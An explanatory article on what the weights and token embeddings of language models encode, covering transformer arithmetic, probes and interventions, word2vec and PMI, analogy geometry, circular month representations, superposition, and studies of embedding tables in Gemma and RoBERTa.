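# Meaning in the weights and token embeddings of language models, and what it shows about their internal representations

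## Weights, token vectors and activations in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's weights, or parameters, are numbers, often billions of them, that hold what it has learned from its training text. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. Some of them form a table with one row per token. Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The rows start out random, but after training, words with related meanings tend to have similar rows, so the row for "Tuesday" is nearer to the row for "Thursday" than to the row for "copper".

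Researchers have inferred a lot from this resemblance. It may show that the model has something like a representation of meaning and relies on it, but it may also be a by-product of which words occur together in text, or of the method researchers used to find it. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know which part of the model a vector comes from and what researchers mean when they say it "represents" something.

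### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Most of those that generate text are "decoder-only", meaning the computation at each position in the text can use earlier positions but not later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic in full.

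A tokenizer is a fixed procedure that runs before the network. It splits the input "The lake froze", for example, into the tokens "The", "lake" and "froze" and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. It splits rarer words into several tokens. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the names of about 77,000 places and historical figures through the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models, and found that 97% of them took more than one token. Most of those names therefore have no row of their own in the table.

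The embedding matrix, W_E, is a table with one row per vocabulary token and d columns, where d is the width of the model (4,096 in Meta's Llama-2-7B). The model uses the number for "lake" to find the matching row, and copies out that row as the token embedding. Some models then add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, while others encode position later, inside attention.

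The three copied rows are the starting values of three running vectors, one per position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called such a vector a residual stream. Every component of every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it. Each layer adds to the stream twice.

Attention comes first and moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own query, key, value and output weight matrices. At the position of "froze", a head uses the query and key matrices to compute a share for every position so far from the stream vectors. The shares sum to one. The head then multiplies each position's vector by the value and output matrices and adds up the results in proportion to the shares. If most of the total goes to "lake", the head adds information about the lake to the vector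 at "froze". The literature calls the shares "attention weights", an unfortunate name because the model computes them afresh for each input rather than having them fixed by training.

The feed-forward block follows and works on each position separately. It has two weight matrices, W_in and W_out, and computes

FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

where x is the stream vector and g is a simple nonlinear function. The block consists of many neurons, and each neuron pairs one column of W_in with one row of W_out. The model takes the dot product of x with the column (multiply the entries pair by pair and add up the products), applies g, and adds that much of the row to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe the columns as pattern detectors. Both the column and the row have d entries, exactly as a token embedding has, so one can compare a weight vector from deep inside the model with the row for "lake",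 entry by entry.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column per vocabulary token. The result is one score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "over", "solid" and "banana", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

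Every component adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are a sum of separate terms, one for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block, and one for the token embedding of "froze". (This ignores layer normalization, a rescaling step that current models apply before each block.) The input table therefore affects the output directly as well as through the layers.

### Weights and activations

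All the matrices named so far consist of weights, which are the same for every input. The vectors the model computes from an input are activations, and they depend on that input. For example, the embedding row for "froze" is the same in "The lake froze" and "The screen froze", but the stream vector at "froze" after layer 10 will differ because attention has by then mixed in information from the earlier words.

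At layer 0, the point before the model's first layer, the activation at a position is a copy of a row of weights from the embedding matrix, sometimes with a position vector added. Measurements of the embedding matrix therefore concern what training stored about a token in isolation, while measurements at layer 10 concern how the model represents that token in a particular text.

Published work often doesn't make the difference clear. Ferrando and colleagues use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably, and Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that the activation spaces for words are often called "embeddings". A phrase like "the model's word embeddings" can mean rows of a weight matrix or activations from the twentieth layer, so readers have to check which.

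### Comparing vectors

A vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, usually called a latent space. The token embeddings lie in one such space, and each layer's activations lie in their own. These spaces all have d dimensions, but a given direction does not necessarily mean the same thing in each.

The standard measure of resemblance between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

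cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the dot product and |a| is the length of a. In two dimensions, take a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). The dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For a and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, although (6, 8) lies farther from a than b does, because the measure ignores length. For a and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0, and for vectors that point in opposite directions it is −1.

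The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. If points are spread out close to the diagonal of a square, for example, the first component runs along that diagonal. Researchers often keep only the first two or three components so they can plot vectors with thousands of dimensions on a page. The plot shows the directions in which the vectors vary most, which may not be the meaningful ones.

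Nearness in such a space can reflect meaning because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an old idea in linguistics called the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Static word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe rest on this idea. They give each word one fixed vector computed from a body of text, and a good deal of mathematical work describes how counts of neighbouring words shape the geometry of these vectors.

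### One table or two

A language model has two vectors for each token, a row of the embedding matrix W_E and a column of the unembedding matrix W_U. In a tied model the two vectors are identical, because W_U is the transpose of W_E, whereas in an untied model training adjusts them separately.

Tying saves parameters, and it saves a larger share of them in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices make up 73.4% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia and about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. GPT-2 and Gemma tie the matrices, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties them in models with up to 4 billion parameters, but not in those with 8 billion or more.

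An input row has to give the first layers something to work with, while an output column has to produce a high score when its token is likely to come next. A tied model uses one matrix for both. Lopardo and colleagues tested which use shapes that matrix more by comparing two training runs of the small model OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. Separate runs produce vectors in unrelated coordinates, so the researchers fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other before measuring the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for each token. The tied matrix was more similar to the untied output matrix (0.72) than to the untied input matrix (0.53).

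Their explanation is that the output side receives much larger corrections than the input side early in training. After 20,000 steps of the untied run, the output matrix had a cosine similarity of about 0.56 with its random starting point, while the input matrix was still at 0.87. When they scaled up the corrections on the input side of a tied model, the bias shrank, which supports the explanation fairly directly. The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed a gap in the same direction (0.64 against 0.51). Findings about GPT-2's token embeddings are therefore largely about next-token prediction, and may not apply to Llama 3's input embedding table.

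### Probes and interventions

Unlike cosine similarity and principal components, a probe needs labels. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts a property from a vector. To fit one, researchers collect vectors for which the property is known, such as the activations for city names together with each city's latitude. If the probe predicts well for cities it was not fitted on, the property is decodable. Testing on held-out cities is essential because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can split a dozen vectors into practically any two groups, whether or not the grouping is meaningful.

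When a linear probe fails to find a feature, the network may still represent it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with two independent on/off features stored on a single axis, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear decoder explains at most half the variance of either feature, but a decoder with one simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly when both are rare.

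In an intervention, the experimenter edits weights or activations, lets the model continue running, and records the effect on the output. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce an effect, while removing it tests whether the effect depends on it. In *Steering the Language Axis*, a 2026 study of output language, adding an axis derived from principal components was enough to change the language in which a model wrote, but removing that axis did not fully suppress the language, particularly for Spanish. The model apparently holds information about output language in more than one place.

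### What "represents" can mean

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine learning applies the word "representation" so liberally that it no longer picks out anything especially useful. In work on language models, "the model represents X" can carry any of three claims:

- a probe can decode X from the vectors;
- the arrangement of the vectors matches the arrangement of X;
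- the model uses that arrangement to produce its output.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. For example, if a probe fitted on the vectors of eight months correctly sorts the other four into warm and cold, then season is decodable from the vectors. But this only requires a single plane that separates warm months from cold ones, and the months on each side of it could be in any order.

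To claim a matching arrangement, one would have to show, for instance, that the twelve month vectors lie roughly on a ring in calendar order, with December next to January. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. Williams cites a study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the activations for colour words with a three-dimensional map of perceived colour and found a modest but statistically significant match. He warns that such correspondences are easy to find. The match may be a coincidence, or the vectors may follow some other structure, such as the statistics of text, that happens to have the same shape. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and outside properties grows with the size of the model, so a larger model may look better aligned with the world only because there are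 more chances for a match.

Showing that the model uses the ring requires an intervention. If someone moved the vector for June along the ring to where August lies, and the model then gave October as the month two months later, that would be evidence that it uses the ring. Decoding cannot provide this evidence, however accurate it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a request. The result shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since something in an earlier layer may be producing both the activations and the refusal.

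Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the right answer is known because each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point.

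But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the depth and distance directions do help compute where attention goes. Whether a model appears to use a direction can therefore depend on where researchers intervene.

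## How word co-occurrence produces geometric structure

Much of the arrangement of word vectors comes from how often words appear near each other. The effect is easiest to see in word2vec, a program that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. Word2vec has no attention, so its static vectors can hold only information from neighbouring words. It is simple enough that researchers can derive the geometry of its vectors from the co-occurrence counts. Its vectors also show several patterns that researchers later reported in large language models.

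### Pointwise mutual information and word2vec

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

P(w) and P(c) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(w, c) is the share of neighbouring pairs that consist of w and c. Suppose "snow" makes up 1% of a text and "ski" 2%. If the two words occurred independently, they would form 0.02% of neighbouring pairs. If they form 0.08% instead, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often than that.

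Word2vec learns word vectors without computing this quantity. In its popular version, skip-gram with negative sampling, each word has one vector, w, for its role as a word and another, c, for its role as a neighbour. The program moves a window of a few words through the text and pairs each word with its neighbours in the window. For every real pair, it draws k random pairs as counterexamples, and it adjusts the vectors so that the dot product w · c is high for real pairs and low for random ones.

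Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out where this process ends up. Let x be the dot product for one pair, A the number of times the pair occurs in the text, and B the number of times one would expect it among the counterexamples. The pair contributes

A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

to the total that training maximizes. The slope is zero when A σ(−x) = B σ(x), which simplifies to eˣ = A/B. B is k times the chance-level count, so

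w · c = log (A/B) = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5, the target for "snow" and "ski" is 1.39 − 1.61, or −0.22. Word2vec thus factorizes a very large table of shifted PMI values, approximating it by the product of two narrow tables, the word vectors and the context vectors. This expresses the distributional hypothesis algebraically, because two words with the same PMI for every neighbour get the same vector, provided the context vectors cover all directions of the space.

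The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to vary independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of about 190,000 words. With k = 1, the training objective was 29% away from its best possible value at 500 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000. Frequent pairs count for more in training, so the errors are mostly in rare pairs.

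### Why king − man + woman lands near queen

The best-known pattern in these vectors is the analogy. Subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "king", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". To see why, suppose that for every context word χ

P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) = P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman)

where P(χ | king) is the probability of finding χ near "king". If "her" is a third as common near "king" as near "queen", it must also be a third as common near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" may be common near both royal words and rare near the other two, which makes both ratios 1.

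PMI(χ, w) equals log P(χ | w) − log P(χ). Taking logarithms of the condition therefore gives

PMI(χ, king) − PMI(χ, queen) = PMI(χ, man) − PMI(χ, woman)

When we replace the PMI values with dot products, the log k terms cancel, leaving (king − queen) · c = (man − woman) · c, where c is the context vector of χ. This holds for every context word. If the context vectors span the space, then king − queen = man − woman, and so king − man + woman = queen.

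Real text meets the condition only roughly. In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) split the gap into three error terms. One measures how well the pair "man, queen" can stand in for "king, woman" in text, and the other two measure statistical dependence between the words within each pair. In their example, the total was smallest for "queen". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives a condition on the four words. A shifted PMI, PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), must be equal for king–queen and man–woman, and equal for king–man and queen–woman. The four vectors must also lie in one plane.

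The analogy still holds after every sentence containing both "king" and "queen" is deleted, although a condition of this kind suggests it should fail. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. In its model, a word is a list of yes/no attributes, coded +1 and −1, and each attribute multiplies the chance of co-occurrence by its own factor. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the whole PMI table contains only as many independent patterns as there are attributes, plus one. A word's vector follows directly from its attributes. With (royal, female) as the attributes, "king" is (1, −1), "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (−1, 1), so king − man + woman is (1, 1), which is "queen".

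Since the attributes affect co-occurrence across the whole vocabulary, deleting a few pairs hardly changes the main patterns. In simulations by Korchinski and colleagues, analogies also still held despite added noise and the removal of most words. In Wikipedia, the patterns in the co-occurrence table vary widely in strength. This conflicts with some earlier theories, which assumed that meaning spreads evenly in all directions and would therefore make the patterns equally strong.

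The standard test is a poor measure of how well real word vectors solve analogies. It uses 19,544 problems of the form "man is to woman as king is to ...". To solve this one, researchers compute king + (woman − man) and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that in 93% of problems the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in this example). Researchers usually exclude the three input words from the possible answers, so the scores don't reflect this failure.

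Even with the input words excluded, the method often gets answers right for the wrong reason. On plurals, Linzen got 70% of answers right by ignoring the first pair and taking the nearest neighbour of the starting word. He still got 45% right by moving in the opposite direction to the one the analogy calls for. When he reversed the city-to-state problems, so that the task was to get from a state to a city, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%. That drop may be because a state has many cities, but reversing the problems on well-known capitals also lowered accuracy, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has only one capital.

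The offsets carry some information, since the full method beat these shortcuts in every category, and beat the nearest-neighbour shortcut by an average of 36 percentage points. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) recommends that researchers drop the standard test, but argues that offsets may encode a regularity even if they are not similar enough to pass it. The derivation therefore explains a real tendency in the vectors, but the published accuracy figures overstate its strength.

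### Circles, lines and maps

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the argument from attributes that are either present or absent, such as "royal", to months, years and places, which vary by degrees. They assume that how often two words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance in time or space between what they refer to, so that "January" co-occurs with "March" as often as "June" does with "August". This assumption holds quite well for months and years in Wikipedia, where co-occurrence declines roughly exponentially with distance.

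The derivation needs one piece of linear algebra. An eigenvector of a square table is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when one multiplies it by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that models like word2vec learn, to a good approximation, the leading eigenvectors of a normalized co-occurrence table. Its entries are

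(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The matrix entries are close to pointwise mutual information (PMI) when two words co-occur about as often as chance predicts. They always lie between −2 and 2, whereas the PMI of two words that never co-occur is minus infinity. Each principal component of the learned vectors is an eigenvector of the matrix, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Four seasons are enough to show what happens. Let the entry be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 for opposites:

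| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row is the row above it shifted by one place. Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0) and multiply. The spring row gives 1, the summer row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the autumn row −1 and the winter row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The list comes back unchanged, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The full set is:

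- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2
- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 1
- (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0

The list of ones has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average vector, as principal component analysis does, removes it. The list with eigenvalue 0 contributes nothing. The remaining two lists give each season a pair of coordinates: spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0) and winter (0, −1), all multiplied by 1/√2 when the eigenvectors are scaled to length one. These points lie on a circle in calendar order. The table determines their arrangement only up to rotation, so any season could be at (1, 0).

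The two lists are a cosine and a sine wave, sampled at four points of the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that any table with this shift symmetry has waves as eigenvectors. For twelve months, the pair of waves with one cycle a year gives a circle. Waves with two cycles a year have smaller amplitude, and in a three-dimensional plot they bend the circle into a saddle. Historical years don't wrap around, so their waves give an open curve with ripples. For places, the waves run across the map.

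Any position along a line is approximately a weighted sum of such waves. Co-occurrence alone is therefore enough for a linear probe to recover a year or a latitude from the vectors, and the error shrinks as the probe uses more components.

The researchers compared these predictions with vectors from two transformers. They tested months, years and the 48 contiguous US states in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with two billion parameters, and only the states in EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that turns texts into vectors. The predicted shapes appeared in both models. The Gemma 2 vectors were residual-stream activations from prompts such as "The month of the year is January", so they reflect what the model computes in context and provide little evidence about its token embedding table.

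Most of the departures from the predicted geometry have simple explanations. The static vector for "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma 2, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer when the prompt was only that word, but moved onto it with the longer prompt. Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so its representations of 1735 and 1835 were more similar than expected for years a century apart. The largest component for the states separated two-token names such as "West Virginia" from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. The two world wars caused kinks in the curve of years in the static vectors. The theory predicts the relative size of the waves better than their absolute size because it assumes the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, when the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

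Karkada and colleagues then took a table of co-occurrences among 25,000 words in Wikipedia, set every month–month entry to the level expected by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the result. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the analysis left out "May"). Other words supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more with "December" and "beach" more with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Thousands of words vary with the season, so altering the 144 month–month entries makes little difference.

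The experiment used only static vectors. Its results make it likely that the circle in Gemma 2 would survive similar gaps in its training text, but nobody retrained Gemma 2 to test this.

### Early transformer weights

A transformer doesn't factorize a co-occurrence table. It learns to predict the next token, and it is not obvious that the same statistics should shape its weights. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, addressed this by calculating what the first steps of training do to each weight matrix. Their model has attention but no feed-forward blocks, gives each token a dimension of its own, and starts with weights at or very near zero. Training then makes many small corrections of step size η. For this early period they found that three tables of text statistics account for nearly all of the weights:

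- The bigram mapping, B, records how often token j comes directly after token i, compared with a uniform guess. In a corpus of children's stories, "red" scores high with "ball", "car" and "truck".
- The interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, records how similar the tokens before i are to the tokens before j. It links "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared".
- The context mapping, Φ, records how often j occurs anywhere earlier in a text that leads up to i. It links "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "water".

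The bigram mapping shows how text statistics get into the weights. An untrained model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the probability 1/V. The first correction is proportional to the observed frequencies minus the predicted ones, and an entry of B is exactly that difference:

Bᵢⱼ = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/V

After s steps the output matrix is therefore close to sηB. The value matrix gets its corrections through the output matrix, so it grows more slowly, in proportion to η². Its leading term is ΦᵀBᵀ. The combined query and key matrix depends on both of these matrices and grows in proportion to η⁴. Its leading term combines the interchangeability and context mappings, which directs attention to the earlier tokens that are most informative about the next one. At this stage the formulas are the same for every layer.

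The mappings also show why nearness in a vector space is an imperfect guide to meaning. The interchangeability mapping places "happy" and "sad" near each other because they follow the same words, even though they are opposites.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this type on simple stories with a 3,000-word vocabulary. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 210, so the model was still far from fluent.

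The researchers could not directly compare the weights of a real language model, Pythia-1.4B, with the formulas, because the model has feed-forward blocks and compresses its tokens into far fewer dimensions. Instead, they ran each vocabulary token through the model by itself, measured how similar the tokens were to one another at each layer, and compared the results with the pattern predicted from 100,000 samples of web text. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer, except for the first layer's attention weights. The agreement later declined, starting in the earlier layers. Pythia's representations seem to start from simple text statistics of this kind, and a fully trained model retains part of them alongside what it learns later.

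### Correlated features in superposition

A model's vectors have fewer dimensions than there are features to store, so the model stores features along directions that are not quite at right angles. This is called superposition, and it means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. In language models, related words tend to cluster, and months form rings. The usual account of superposition does not predict these patterns, because it treats the interference between features as noise and expects features to lie as far apart as they can, with a nonlinearity to filter out the interference that remains. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mismatch to the assumption that features occur independently, when in fact some words tend to occur together.

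They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The input was a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. If fⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate for word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where wᵢ is the learned vector for word i, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum in the middle is the interference. If the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, then the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", and in real text that is usually a help. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

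For example, when "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the network accounted for more than half of the variance in whether the word was there, because related words such as the band members' surnames helped reconstruct it. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

How much of this structure appears depends on how many dimensions are available for the vocabulary. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the vectors formed distinct clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters faded, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training. Keeping features apart takes a total squared weight of about one per feature, while sharing the main patterns of the data takes only about one per dimension, so the penalty favours sharing.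 As dimensions increased further, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles with each other, while those for the Roman numerals were still in order. A model that doesn't arrange the months in a ring may therefore still have learned them, but had enough dimensions to store them separately.

With 1,000 dimensions, the autoencoder's month vectors formed a circle. Prieto and colleagues got the same shape when they applied principal component analysis directly to the records of which months occur in which passages, without a network. The autoencoder only had to reproduce its input. It never had to count months or put them in order, and the circle served only as compression. Rich geometry can therefore appear in a network that performs no computation requiring it, so a ring of months in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model reasons with a calendar.

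The researchers make an exception for what they call value-coding features, which hold a quantity that a linear probe can read, such as a longitude or the sine of an angle. These features form rings and clusters because the task requires the quantities. Presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there, such as the word "cat", form these shapes only if the features are correlated in the data and space is limited.

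Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. They used the 1,000 largest cities and included each pair only once, so the data contained no co-occurrence pattern to learn from. The network still formed a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it was not fitted on with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers kept only the directions that carry the coordinates, removing over 90% of the dimensions, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22%, about the level of guessing among four quadrants. A network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, gave a similar result, with 94% accuracy using only the sine and cosine directions and 3% without them.

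Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches how its features occur together in the data. If it does, correlation can explain the shape, and if the inputs were uncorrelated, the task must have produced it. The check works well in small networks, where the experimenter controls the data. It is harder to apply to months in a language model, because months co-occur in a yearly cycle and the model also has to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November, so either could explain why the months form a circle. Karkada and colleagues hold that language models use these shapes in computation, and they cite other groups' work on arithmetic and line breaks, but their own theory predicts the circle whether or not a model uses it.

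## What the token embedding matrices of language models contain

Researchers can study a model's embedding table without running the model. The mathematics of co-occurrence suggests that its rows should reflect a good deal of meaning. Direct measurements confirm this, but also show traces of spelling, word frequency and incidental effects of training.

### Human ratings and antonym directions

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold or soft–hard. Ratings on dozens of scales reduce, with little loss, to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same structure in the embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

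The human data came from an online survey in which 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words on 40 scales. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers dropped 59 words that are not single tokens in the models, and 12 scales that nearly duplicated others, produced too much disagreement, or had too few antonyms. That left 301 words and 28 scales.

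For each scale they took ten pairs of antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel", and averaged the differences between their rows:

d = (1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / |aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻|

Here aⱼ⁺ and aⱼ⁻ are the rows for the two words in pair j, and N is 10. Dividing each difference by its length makes every pair count equally. For example, with two pairs in two dimensions, differences of (3, 4) and (0, 2) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and their average, d, is (0.3, 0.9). A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its row and d. A word whose row is (1, 3) would score 1, and a word whose row is (3, −1) would score 0.

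The correlations between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, which is high for ratings this noisy. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

The scales also correlate with one another much as they do in the survey. For example, people who call something soft tend to call it kind as well. Kozlowski and colleagues computed the correlation between every two scales, once from the ratings and once from the 12-billion-parameter model's scores, and the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82. Many of the 28 directions had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3 with one another, although a space with thousands of dimensions has room for all 28 to be at right angles. Correlated features in Prieto and colleagues' small autoencoders had similarly overlapping directions.

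Three principal components explained 40 to 55% of the variance in the models' scores. If the scales were unrelated, three components would explain about 11%. The first clearly matched evaluation, and the third roughly matched activity. The second, which the researchers called "vibrancy", ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy" and did not match potency.

They then tested whether the rows affect the model's answers. They asked a model whether it associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the relative probability of the two answers. They edited the row for "winter" by adding the beautiful–ugly direction at 35% of the row's length, then rescaling the row to its original length. Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model associate it more with "kind". Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine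 similarity between the two scales' directions. It reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model and was weaker in the larger ones.

The experiment shows that the geometry of the table affects the output, but it is less clear how. Gemma uses one table for input and output, so the added direction is made of the same kind of vectors that later score the answers. If attention copied part of the row for "winter" to the final position, the score for "kind" would rise relative to "cruel" by an amount that depends on the angle between the two directions, without the model having to infer anything about winter. But the same relationship appeared in the Llama and Qwen families, which include models with separate tables, so direct copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

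### Clusters of tokens in RoBERTa

Some philosophers and psycholinguists doubt that words need stored meanings. On this view, which the philosopher François Recanati called "meaning eliminativism", people can work out what an utterance means without a fixed entry for each word. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) tests a version of this idea for language models. In this version, the rows of the token embedding matrix might be placeholders, or might hold only information about grammar and word form, and attention would add the meaning from context.

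One study used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. Its token embedding table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers. The researchers divided the rows into 200 clusters using k-means, which assigns each row to the group whose average is nearest, and read through the clusters. They set aside 74 as uninteresting, mostly symbols, word fragments and very small groups. Many others reflected capitalization, part of speech or endings such as "-ing". But 67 were fairly clear groupings by meaning, including body parts, time zones, smells and Halloween figures.

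Some of these clusters reflect facts about the world more than the meanings of words. One contains "Trump", "Obama", "Putin" and "Tillerson". It is debatable whether being a politician is part of what a name means, but names that occur in the same kind of news story would fall in the same cluster either way.

People reading through clusters can see the patterns they hope to find, so the researchers added a statistical test using published ratings of words for properties such as valence, or how pleasant a word is. In one cluster, with "horrible" and "disgusting" near its centre, 79% of the 340 rated words scored below 4 on the valence scale, compared with 18% of the whole rated vocabulary. The researchers calculated how improbable a cluster's distribution of ratings would be if its words were drawn at random, and compared the result with 100,000 random draws of the same size. They counted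 a cluster as sensitive to the rated property if fewer than 5 of the 100,000 draws were as improbable.

| Measure | What it rates | Rated tokens | Sensitive clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Whether the word refers to something perceptible | 12,334 | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | The age at which people learn the word | 10,574 | 36 |
| Valence | How pleasant the word is | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity | Whether the word's form resembles its meaning | 8,909 | 9 |
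| Taboo | How far it is a swear word | 1,085 | 6 |

73 clusters were sensitive to at least one measure. With 1,000 tests at this threshold, chance would produce almost no false positives. Still, the results in the last two rows of the table are weak. Two of the six taboo clusters contained only one rated word, and Grindrod and Grindrod suspect that the iconicity result reflects word length. A cluster can also be sensitive to a measure without being about it. For example, the medical cluster counted as sensitive to taboo, probably because of words like "cancer".

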